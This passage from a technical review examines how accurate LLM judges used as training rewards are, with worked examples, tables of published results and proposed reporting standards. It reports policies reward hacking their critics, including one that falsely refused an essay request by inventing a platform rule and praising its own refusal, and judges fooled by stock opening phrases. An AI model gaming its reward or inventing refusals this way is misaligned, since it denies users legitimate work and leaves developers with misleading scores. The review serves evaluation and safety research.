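| 16 | 98% | 71% | 28% |
| 64 | 100% | 27% | 73% |
| 256 | 100% | 1% | 99% |

The share of kept answers that people accept peaks at about 74%, with 11 answers per prompt. With more answers per prompt, the kept answers get worse while the critic's scores continue to rise. Reinforcement learning, which also favors high-scoring answers, has a similar effect.

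Ordinary random noise in a critic's scores is less harmful. If scores and true quality both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.7, the highest-scoring of 16 answers is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean in score and 1.24 above in quality. Scores overstate the gain, but stricter selection still improves quality. It lowers quality only when bad answers are common enough among the very highest scores.

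A calibration set can miss such errors. In the example, 100 random answers have a 13% chance of containing no overrated ones, and the critic would then appear perfect. A developer can get some warning by checking whether human ratings stop rising among the answers the critic scores highest. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses human-rated summaries to predict how human ratings will change as selection on a critic's scores gets stronger. Adding a second-order term, which lets the predicted curve bend, reduced prediction error by 27.1% for a reward model and 24.5% for a prompted judge. But no such method can account for a kind of output that the rated sample does not contain.

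Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the standard account of this problem, called over-optimization, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold" reward model in place of people to label the critics' training data and grade the resulting policies. As training continued, each policy's rewards from its own critic kept rising, but its gold scores eventually fell. According to *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), over-optimization measured this way follows predictable scaling laws.

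Newer critics show the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a study of rubric graders, the gold score rose and then declined while the training judge's score kept improving. *Rubric Dropout* argues that a judge that was merely too generous would shift the gold curve by a constant amount, not bend it downward. It proposes randomly omitting some of the rubric's criteria at each step so that the policy can't rely on a fixed template.

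Over-optimization can also change which critic looks better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) rated policies on an Elo scale, where a higher rating means winning more comparisons. One policy, trained with a fine-tuned critic that reasoned before its verdict, peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the step-460 version would lose to the peak version about 85% of the time. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the critic was rated 542 at that step. The fine-tuned critic was better for short training runs and slightly worse for long ones. Among critics that answered without reasoning, the fine-tuned one stayed ahead throughout.

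### Better policies make less obvious mistakes

On-policy accuracy can also fall without exploitation, because a more capable model's mistakes are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. To compare the solvers fairly, they measured specificity only on problems that every model got wrong at least once.

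On math problems, Qwen2.5-72B had a specificity of 0.68 when judging solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.17 when judging solutions by the stronger Qwen3-32B, meaning it accepted 83% of the stronger model's wrong solutions. Specificity fell in the same way for nearly all the judges and in all three subject areas, while sensitivity rose slightly. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models tend to carry an early mistake through a consistent argument. Using a better judge did not solve the problem, since GPT-4o filtered the strongest models' solutions little better than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did.

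Precision can rise despite this decline. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 0.95 for both solvers, and the weaker solver is right 30% of the time and the stronger one 70%. Precision then rises from 56% to 73%, even though J falls from 0.63 to 0.12. The accepted solutions are better mainly because the stronger solver makes fewer mistakes. The judge adds only three percentage points to the 70% precision that accepting all of the stronger solver's solutions would give.

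These results compare different models, not one policy at different stages of training, and a policy may change less during a single training run. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) is more direct evidence for a critic that changes during training. It trained a policy to write abstracts for medical research grants, together with a judge that learned to detect generated ones. The judge's accuracy on the policy's current output repeatedly fell and recovered, as the policy developed new habits that the judge took time to learn to detect. Its accuracy on stored output from earlier in training stayed high, so testing on stored output alone would not have revealed any of these drops.

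### How wrong rewards accumulate

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked a rubric grader's errors during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B deciding which criteria each answer met. Every 25 steps, a panel of three leading models graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions against the same rubrics. To isolate what training had just taught the policy, Mahmoud and colleagues counted only criteria that the critic credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one:

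exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

| Critic and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
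| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A developer who knew only that GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria would not have expected most of its new credits to be wrong by the end of training. However, the exploitation rate can rise without any increase in wrong credits if real improvements become rarer. For example, if 39 of 100 new credits are wrong at first and the number of correct ones later falls from 61 to 21, the rate rises to 65% with the same 39 mistakes.

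The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini did get worse on HealthBench. Its score peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the stronger critic was still improving at the end, when it reached 0.316. Each setting had only one training run. The panel members are also models, though their agreement with human graders was in the range that other studies report between people.

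The kinds of mistakes the critic made barely changed during training. The most common, about a third of the total, was marking a criterion as met when the answer satisfied only one of its several requirements. People checking the critic's judgments of the starting model's answers could therefore have found most of its weaknesses, but they could not have learned how often the policy would come to exploit them.

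*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used an exact checker to measure the gap between a flawed reward and the true one. The policy had to name the features that determined a decision. One flawed checker measured only recall, so it did not penalize extra features. When trained on that checker's reward, the policy went from naming 6.1 features on average to naming 7.4, and its reward reached 0.974. Its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.692. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to 0.871.

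A critic that is too lenient overall can also train a policy to answer when it should say "I don't know". In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a policy gets a reward of 1 for an answer the judge accepts, 0 for one it rejects and 0.5 for "I don't know". Answering therefore gives a higher average reward than "I don't know" only if the judge accepts more than half of the policy's answers. One judge, at its default threshold, accepted 70–80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies learned to answer everything. The researchers then made the judges stricter, in some runs by setting the threshold so that a judge accepted as many answers as were correct according to the answer key. A threshold chosen this way fits only the policy whose answers the developer used to set it.

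Blocking one exploit may lead the policy to another. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) trained models to answer questions from retrieved documents and rewarded them for staying faithful to those documents. The policy learned to copy from the documents and almost stopped writing its own sentences, and each standard defense replaced one shortcut with another. GRPO assigns a single advantage to the whole answer, so a copied sentence in a high-scoring answer becomes more probable along with the useful ones. The paper therefore rewards each sentence separately.

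### Checking the critic at several checkpoints

To measure on-policy accuracy, a developer needs human labels for outputs from different stages of training. A reasonable procedure is as follows.

1. Save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at regular intervals, and include the starting model and the final one.
2. Choose prompts that played no part in tuning the critic, and have every checkpoint answer the same ones.
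3. Run the critic with exactly the instructions and rules that it has in training. Sample both accepted and rejected outputs, and reweight the results if the sampling rates differ.
4. Mix outputs from all the checkpoints in random order and have people label them without seeing the critic's verdict or the checkpoint. Otherwise, a gradual change in the labellers' standards could look like a change in the critic.
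5. Report sensitivity and specificity for each checkpoint, with confidence intervals, beside the shares that people and the critic accept.

For the critic in the running example, the results might look like this:

| Training step | People accept | Critic accepts | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 45% | 58% | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 45% | 76% | 0.95 | 0.40 |

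Between steps 100 and 200, the average reward rises by 18 points but the policy doesn't improve, so the developer should use the checkpoint from around step 100 or replace the critic. The developer would miss this by relying on the error rates from step 0. Using those rates in the Rogan-Gladen formula to correct the final pass rate would give an estimate of 81%, when people would accept only 45% of the outputs. Pooling equal samples from the three checkpoints would give a specificity of 0.68, far above the 0.40 at the final checkpoint.

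Measuring a specificity near 0.40 to within ten percentage points takes about 100 unacceptable answers. If 45% of answers are acceptable, that means labelling about 180 random answers per checkpoint.

The checks also have to continue late into training, because a policy can take hundreds of steps to start exploiting a judge's bias. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers built eight biases into judges. Policies exploited six of them, the first after 68 steps and the last after 478, and never exploited the other two.

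Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs neither human labels nor a panel, the self-internalization gap. The developer has the policy write answers with the rubric in view and then calculates how probable the same policy finds those answers with and without it:

gap = average of [log P(answer | prompt) − log P(answer | prompt and rubric)]

with both terms averaged over the fragments of text in each answer. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric as it does with it. In all four runs it correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 or more and peaked within 100 steps of them. The critic's own reward kept rising almost to the end of every run. The gap does not measure the critic's error rates, but it could tell a developer when to collect more human labels.

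To test the critic in their study of step-wise rubrics, Xie and colleagues sampled ten solutions from each of ten checkpoints between steps 20 and 200. The critic, GPT-OSS-20B, decides whether a solution satisfies each rubric item and which reasoning step the item refers to. Two of the authors labelled the solutions' 664 rubric items. The critic agreed with the human labels on 89.3% of the items, with a kappa of 0.76. When the critic and the humans both named a specific step, they chose the same one 80.7% of the time.

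This is better evidence than a test on the starting model's answers alone, because it covers the outputs that the critic labelled in training. But the study reports only pooled figures, which do not show whether accuracy changed during training. The critic and the human labels disagreed on about 71 items. If these were spread evenly, agreement was about 89% throughout. If they all came from the last four checkpoints, agreement was about 73% on those checkpoints and perfect before them. An even decline from 96% to 83% would give the same average.

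Pooling also hides whether the errors raise or lower the reward. Some rubric items describe recommended steps, and others describe pitfalls that lower the reward. A critic that marks items as satisfied too readily would give solutions too much reward on the first kind and too little on the second.

Separate figures for the ten checkpoints would have been imprecise, since each has only about 66 items. The 95% interval around 89% would run from roughly 80% to 95% if the items were independent, and it would be wider because items from the same solution are not. Comparing the first five checkpoints with the last five would be more useful, since each half has about 332 items. The margin of error on the difference would be about five points if the items were independent, or eight if the critic's errors within a solution correlated at 0.3.

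Before training begins, developers can also search for outputs that the critic mislabels. *Jev-as-a-Reward* points out that a judge can confidently label some groups of attacks as safe even when its average accuracy is high.

### Why the final evaluator must be independent

The final evaluation can repeat the critic's mistakes if the evaluator has the same weaknesses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. The gold judge scored about 164,000 answers, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict those scores, some by reasoning first and others without reasoning. Each of these critics was then used to train policies, which the gold judge graded.

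| Critic | Agreement with the gold judge (alpha) | Scores of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | High from the critic, low from the gold judge |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 0.897 | High from the critic, low from the gold judge |
| 4B, reasoning, not trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.851 | High from the critic, low from the gold judge |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.859 | High from both |
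| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.893 | High from both |

A critic's agreement with the gold judge before training did not predict the training outcome. The critic with the highest agreement trained policies that the gold judge scored poorly, and two 4B critics whose agreement differed by less than a point had opposite results.

The policies' answers show that critics trained on the gold judge's reasoning did not prevent over-optimization, although the gold judge's scores suggest they did. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, one policy refused and claimed that platform rules forbade essays. It then marked the end of its response, praised the refusal, and made up a rule banning exactly what the user had requested. The gold judge rated such answers highly, even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to target the trick.

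This policy also got an inflated score from a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares pairs of answers in Arena-Hard-V2. On the test's creative-writing part, the policy, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, scored 89.6%, above the 85.2% of Gemini 2.5, a far stronger model. It scored lower, 39.1%, on the test's hard prompts, and policies trained from two other models did not match its results on the benchmark.

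The gold judge was a poor final evaluator because the critics had learned from its scores and reasoning, so a policy that learned to exploit a critic's errors was likely to exploit the gold judge's too. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, but different models often make the same mistakes, so its errors may still overlap with the critics'.

An evaluator can also lack independence because it uses the same rubric as the critic. In the medical run with the stronger critic, Mahmoud and colleagues had a three-model panel compare the trained policy's answers with the starting model's. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for accuracy and 2.91 points lower for conciseness. In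 a sample of prompts, about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content, so the panel could apply the rubrics correctly and still reward worse answers.

Unusually high scores can indicate that the critic and the evaluator share a bias. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained one model to imitate a model family's reasoning and a critic to distinguish the imitations from genuine texts. An outside judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, estimated how likely each text was to be genuine. Genuine texts averaged 0.66, and imitations that the critic had picked as the best of four averaged 0.82. The imitations can't be more genuine than the real texts, so the critic and the judge probably favor some of the same surface features. But part of the gap may come from selection, since nobody picked the best of four genuine texts for comparison.

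The final evaluator should therefore have supplied neither rewards nor labels for the critic, and it should judge the whole output, not just the rubric's criteria. The developer should not use the evaluator's scores to choose among checkpoints, because that would again select for its mistakes. People who took no part in building the critic can meet these conditions, and even a small sample may be enough to expose a crude exploit. Liu and colleagues discovered the false refusals by reading the policy's answers, and all 100 they read used the same strategy.

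## What published papers report and leave out

Most papers that use a language model as a judge do not compare its verdicts with people's. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation, such as translation, summarisation and dialogue, from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 679 used a judge, and 254 of those (37.4%) compared it with human evaluation.

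In 2025 alone, 16% of all papers made the comparison. This is higher than the share for the whole period because more papers used judges, which were rare before 2023 but appeared in 46% of papers in 2025. Among the 2025 papers that used judges, about 35% made the comparison, roughly the same share as over the whole period.

Of the 425 papers that used a judge without comparing it with people, 246 had no human evaluation and 179 had one. In about three quarters of those 179, people and the judge rated at least one of the same qualities, so many of these papers could probably have made the comparison with little extra work.

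For this review, three models answered a fixed set of questions about each of 14,171 papers, and a fourth checked the combined answers. On a sample of 110 papers, this process found every judge that human annotators found, but 16% of the papers it flagged had none. The total of 679 papers with a judge may therefore be somewhat too high, although later filtering probably removed some of these mistakes. A model was given a separate prompt to identify which papers compared their judge with people, and nine researchers who checked 90 papers agreed with 88.9% of its decisions. That figure doesn't show whether the model counted too many comparisons or too few. If the error rate were the same across all the papers it examined and every mistake went in one direction, the true number of papers that made a comparison could be from about 206 to 302, or 30–44% of those that used a judge, which is still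 a minority.

In medicine, where a judge's mistakes could harm patients, studies often check LLM judges with few or no human experts. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found 49 studies that used judges on health-related text. Thirteen involved no human expert, and the other 36 involved a median of three. Only five had 20 or more, including HealthBench, which had 262 physicians.

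Papers that do collect human labels often leave out details of how they did it. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 labelling tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. The papers reported how they recruited labellers for 90.4% of tasks and how many items people labelled for 86.0%, but they gave information on training for only 18.7% and released the labelling guidelines for only 34.1%. Papers that used people to evaluate models reported less than papers that used them to build datasets. The true rates may be lower, because the sample came from a search for terms such as "human evaluation", which favors papers that draw attention to their human labels.

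Kunilovskaya and colleagues also used a model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract this information. It matched the final human labels on 79.9% of items, while pairs of people matched each other on 79.2%. This comparison favors the model because people had settled the final labels by discussion. The model's agreement with the individual labels people gave before discussion was 74.8%.

These reviews mostly count judges used to evaluate models, so they are only indirect evidence about critics used in training. Just three of the 49 healthcare studies used a judge to supply rewards or preferences. Gupta and Joshi's survey concerns training, but they selected 58 studies that deal with errors in rewards. Ordinary training papers could report less, because their authors may have thought little about these errors.

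### Critics that nobody compared with people

In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions that another model had written from a collection of about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. Each question came with a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria. The policy received only the question, while the judge, GPT-OSS-20B, also received the rubric and the source passage. On new questions, training raised the average score from 26.1% of available points to 71.7%.

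Bhattarai and colleagues state that they have not measured the judge's agreement with people or with other judges, but they describe four safeguards. The judge runs at a low temperature, which makes its output less random. It must return its scores in a fixed format, and an answer gets zero if the scores are unreadable. It is given the source passage, and the team also tested the policy on questions it had not trained on.

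None of these steps measures the judge's accuracy. A low temperature makes verdicts more consistent but not more correct, and the passage should help the judge spot false claims, though nobody measured how much. The test on new questions shows that the policy did more than memorise its training questions. But the same judge scored that test, so any judge error the policy had learned to exploit would have raised the test score too. The results show that the policy got much better at getting favourable verdicts from GPT-OSS-20B, but not how much of the 46-point gain people would recognise as improvement.

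Other papers check a judge against human judgments, but not the judge that supplied the rewards. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models to talk to simulated users. Some of these users wanted encouragement for a harmful plan, such as taking up smoking to stay thin. A judge based on Llama 3.1 8B predicted how satisfied each user would be, and that prediction was the reward. A different judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored how harmful the responses were.

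The three authors rated 150 responses to check the second judge. They held out one author at a time and compared both that author's ratings and the judge's with the average of the other two authors' ratings. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.807 for the authors and 0.786 for the judge. The comparison is fair because it uses the same reference for both. The paper also reports that the judge underrated harm on one of the advice tasks, giving an average score of 2.5 out of 5 while the authors gave 3.3.

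Eshuijs and colleagues compared the reward judge only with Claude Sonnet 4.6, not with people. The Spearman correlation was 0.572, against 0.830 for the harm scores. They suggest that agreement was low because predicting what a user would like is subjective. Their check supports the findings about which models became more harmful under this reward, but it can't show whether real users would have given similar rewards, a question they leave open.

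Checking the reward judge itself need not be difficult. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026), a policy extracted the factors relevant to sentencing from 200 randomly chosen Chinese court cases, and three legal experts rated the results from 1 to 10. Three candidate judge models rated the same results under the same instructions, and the researchers chose the one that agreed best with the experts, Qwen3-32B, for training. The check therefore tested the judge used in training on the kind of output it would score there. However, it measured agreement by correlation, which can't show whether a judge is too generous overall. The paper reports that every correlation was statistically significant, but with 200 cases even a correlation of about 0.18 would pass its significance test.

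### Figures without direction or uncertainty

Many papers summarise a judge's accuracy in one number. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), another review of medical judges, found a median of 83% across the 13 studies that reported raw agreement with experts. The critic in the running example would be slightly above the median at 86%, yet 40% of the answers it accepts are bad. Readers can't tell from the agreement figure alone whether a judge has this problem.

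Gupta and Joshi describe a similar gap in a training study that used TinyV, a small model that rechecks math answers after a rule-based checker has rejected them. Adding TinyV raised the policy's score by 2.6 to 2.8 points, but the study did not report TinyV's false positive rate. Because TinyV rechecks only rejected answers, it can only turn rejections into acceptances, and each change either corrects a false negative from the first checker or adds a false positive. The missing rate therefore measures the main risk of using TinyV.

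A few extra numbers can fill this gap. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) used judges to detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted, and to detect whether models put such strategies into words. Two people labelled 120 items without seeing the judges' answers. The judges matched them in 211 of 240 comparisons, with a precision of 0.91 and a sensitivity of 0.86. From these figures, a reader can reconstruct the whole confusion matrix:

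| | People: yes | People: no |
|---|---|---|
| Judges: yes | about 111 | about 11 |
| Judges: no | about 18 | about 100 |

Specificity was about 90% and the base rate about 54%. The kappa calculated from the table matches the published 0.76. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.85 between the two people and identifies the categories on which they agreed least, including one with a kappa of only 0.33.

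The treatment of uncertain labels can also change the result. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 between a judge and people, but it counted ambiguous cases as agreement with the judge. Suppose people called 20 of 100 items ambiguous and the judge matched them on 64 of the other 80. If the two labels were equally common, kappa would be 0.60 on the clear items and 0.68 after adding the ambiguous ones as agreements. Readers need the number of ambiguous items to judge how much this rule affected the reported kappas.

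A figure from a small sample can mislead readers if the paper omits the confidence interval or how it chose the items. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, used two judges that agreed on 93.6% of runs, but each matched the human label in only 19 of 25 clear cases. If those cases were a random sample, the 95% interval for the judges' accuracy would be 57% to 89%. But *BAITBENCH* describes the human check as a targeted audit of disagreements and warns that it is not an unbiased estimate of accuracy. Without that warning, a reader might take 76% as the judges' accuracy on ordinary runs, or trust the 93.6% because it comes from a much larger sample.

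*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports more than most papers. It compares judges with five experts on three qualities of proposed scientific laws, and gives confusion matrices and confidence intervals for each quality. For one quality, the intervals account for several labels coming from the same submission. The judges' kappas with the experts' combined labels ranged from 0.77 to 0.84. Comparing a judge with combined labels can make it look more accurate, but the paper also gives the agreement with each expert, which ranged from 0.66 to 0.88. These judges only evaluated models, as in the study of reward hacking.

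### Missing details about people, outputs and models

An agreement figure is hard to interpret if the paper doesn't describe the labellers. Six of the 49 healthcare studies did not state their experts' credentials, so a reader can't tell whether the labels came from specialists or students. By contrast, Eshuijs and colleagues disclosed that they labelled the items themselves, without seeing the judge's score, the model or the training step.

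They also reported that their sample came almost entirely from conversations with users who wanted encouragement, and that responses from late in training were three times as likely to be included as earlier ones. They disclosed a programming error that let in eight conversations with other users. These details show that the alpha of 0.786 applies mainly to the most difficult users and to responses that training had already changed.

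Few papers check critics on outputs from different stages of training. Almost every error rate that Gupta and Joshi collected came from a fixed set of outputs. Readers of such a paper can't tell whether a rising reward comes from better answers or from a critic that makes more mistakes as the policy changes.

Some papers do not describe the critic well enough for anyone to test it again. Li and colleagues found that 40% of the healthcare studies did not report their prompt templates. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier attempt to reproduce papers from two software-engineering conferences. Of the 18 papers that used OpenAI models and released materials, only five had materials complete enough to run, and none of the original results could be fully reproduced.

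Even simple checkers need a full description, because a paper that names the checker but not its settings leaves the checker's false negative rate almost unknown. In an audit by Gupta and Joshi, four configurations of common math checkers judged the same correct answers, each rewritten in an equivalent form. One configuration accepted 53.8% of them and another accepted 95.2%.

Releasing each output with the critic's verdict and the human label would fix several of these problems. Readers could then calculate any measure the paper left out, and other researchers could test a newer critic on the same outputs. Bhattarai and colleagues describe their critic well enough for another team to compare it with people. They name the model, give its settings and print its prompt.

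### Four proposed standards

Several groups have proposed reporting standards for different purposes. Each standard has a weakness when applied to critics used in training.

| Proposal | Written for | Main demands on critics | Weakness for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Joshi's protocol | Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | Both error rates, or J with an interval, on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training | Little guidance on collecting human labels |
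| Yang and colleagues' checklist | Papers on text generation | A comparison with people for each quality the judge scores | Accepts a correlation as enough |
| Baltes and colleagues' guidelines | Software-engineering research | Defined qualities, shared instructions, agreement between labellers, exact model versions | Agreement thresholds hide the direction of error |
| Li and colleagues' MedJUDGE | Medical judges | Expert panels, tests for bias and limits on error, all stricter at higher risk | Limits on error combine false positives and false negatives |

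Gupta and Joshi's protocol is the best starting point for a critic used in training, because it concentrates on the errors that the policy will encounter. It also includes testing judges against deliberate tricks, which can expose weaknesses that agreement on ordinary answers doesn't reveal. In one study they cite, single symbols and stock opening phrases made Llama 3 70B accept 80.6% of wrong answers on average, and GPT-4o 14.6%. The protocol works best where an exact checker can supply the correct label. For essays or legal advice, people have to supply the label, and the protocol includes little guidance on recruiting or training them.

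The software-engineering guidelines by Baltes and colleagues recommend that two or three experts first label a small batch together and write down their decision rules. The experts then label further batches separately, discuss their disagreements and revise the rules until their agreement (alpha) stays above 0.8. The guidelines also recommend checking a sample against human experts even when several models agree. According to Baltes and colleagues, related fields commonly use 100 comparisons without justifying the number.

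A fixed threshold for alpha is less useful for judging the critic itself, because alpha varies with the base rate. The guidelines cite Krippendorff's advice to discard data with an alpha below 0.667 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha up to 0.8. The critic in the running example has an alpha of 0.627 at a base rate of 20%, so a developer following this advice would discard its labels. On easier prompts, where half the answers are acceptable, the same critic would have an alpha of about 0.75, and its labels could be used for tentative conclusions.

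Yang and colleagues allow researchers to report a judge's correlation on a public benchmark instead of collecting new labels, if the benchmark covers the quality in question. This may suit a paper that uses a judge for evaluation in a common setting, but it suits training less well because the benchmark's outputs may look nothing like the policy's. Their demand for a separate check of each quality is still worth adopting. In 70 papers that they had people examine, judges had moderately high median correlations with people on overall quality, but the medians for fluency and coherence were near or below 0.4. A rubric that rewards fluency and coherence separately would use these less reliable scores.

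MedJUDGE sorts medical uses into three levels of risk. At the lowest level, which covers research and education, Li and colleagues recommend experts from a single site, and at the highest they require panels from several institutions. A team keeps adding experts until one more changes the agreement figure by less than 0.05. The framework also limits the chance of an error in the final verdict to 30%, 10% or 5%, depending on the risk, though Li and colleagues describe these limits as provisional. In the running example, even a critic that rejected every answer would meet the limit for low-risk uses. Separate limits for false positives and false negatives would prevent this.

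A published standard may not change reporting much unless reviewers enforce it. In 2022, the main conferences on language technology introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data and human labelling. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no substantial immediate improvement in reporting. Reporting had already been getting better, and it improved more slowly after 2022. The checklist may still have helped, since the improvement might have slowed even more without it.

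### Whether a good policy is evidence enough

A developer might object that these checks are unnecessary if the trained policy does well. Training is meant to produce a good policy, and a critic's accuracy only loosely predicts whether it will. If a paper reports a clear improvement on a trustworthy test of the policy, the developer has the result that matters most.

But a good result can have other causes. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on one math test even when trained on random rewards, though most of the gain vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition. In another study, only correct rewards gave stable gains on a test the model could not have seen. Gupta and Joshi therefore want papers to include control policies trained on random rewards or on rewards for format alone.

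The external tests in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* show why such controls would help. The trained policy improved from 25.2% to 33.9% on GPQA, a hard science test with four options per question. These scores came from answer keys, so they are better evidence than the judge's scores. But the starting model did no better than guessing, and part of the gain could come from learning the expected answer format. Scores on two math tests rose less, by 0.9 and 2.8 points. Bhattarai and colleagues give no intervals and describe the gains as evidence from a single training run.

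A model can also lose abilities while its average score improves. In one study of models that learned from their own majority answers or similar signals, the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7% more, while average accuracy on the first attempt stayed flat or rose. In another study, training Llama 3.2 3B with faulty rewards lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, from 73.9 to 43.9. A developer who tested only the skill being trained could have missed that loss.

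The objection is most convincing when an exact and independent test covers everything the developer wants from the policy. In that case, checking the critic mainly helps to explain failures and to decide whether to reuse the critic on another model. Where no exact test exists, people have to judge the final policy's outputs anyway. If the developer also runs the critic on those outputs, they can use the same human labels to measure both the policy's quality and the critic's current error rates, with almost no extra work.

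### A model report

A developer could publish the following report about the critic in the running example. All figures are invented. In a real report, the developer would also give the exact model version, settings and prompt, and would release the labels.

> A prompted judge accepted or rejected each answer, and its verdict was the reward. The team set aside 400 randomly chosen prompts before anyone tuned the judge's instructions. The policy answered each prompt once at steps 0, 100 and 200 of a single training run. Two trained labellers who had not worked on the judge rated all 1,200 answers in random order, without seeing the judge's verdicts or the training step. They agreed on 90% of the answers (kappa 0.78), and a third labeller settled the rest.

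| Step | People accept | Judge accepts | Acceptable answers that the judge accepts | Unacceptable answers that the judge rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 of 400 | 120 of 400 | 72 of 80 (81–95%) | 272 of 320 (81–88%) |
| 100 | 180 of 400 | 232 of 400 | 166 of 180 (87–95%) | 154 of 220 (64–76%) |
| 200 | 180 of 400 | 303 of 400 | 171 of 180 (91–97%) | 88 of 220 (34–47%) |

> The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Six of the 48 unacceptable answers that the judge accepted at step 0 cited a source that did not exist, as did 101 of the 132 it accepted at step 200. The team therefore kept the policy from step 100. Other labellers then rated answers to 300 new prompts. They accepted 44% (38–50%) of this policy's answers and 21% (17–26%) of those from a control policy trained on random rewards.

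The report gives counts, so readers can calculate figures it does not state. For example, the judge's precision at step 100 was 72% (166 out of 232). Checking the judge took about 2,520 human labels, including the third labeller's. At a dollar each, the low end of Lambert's range for human labels, they would cost about $2,500.
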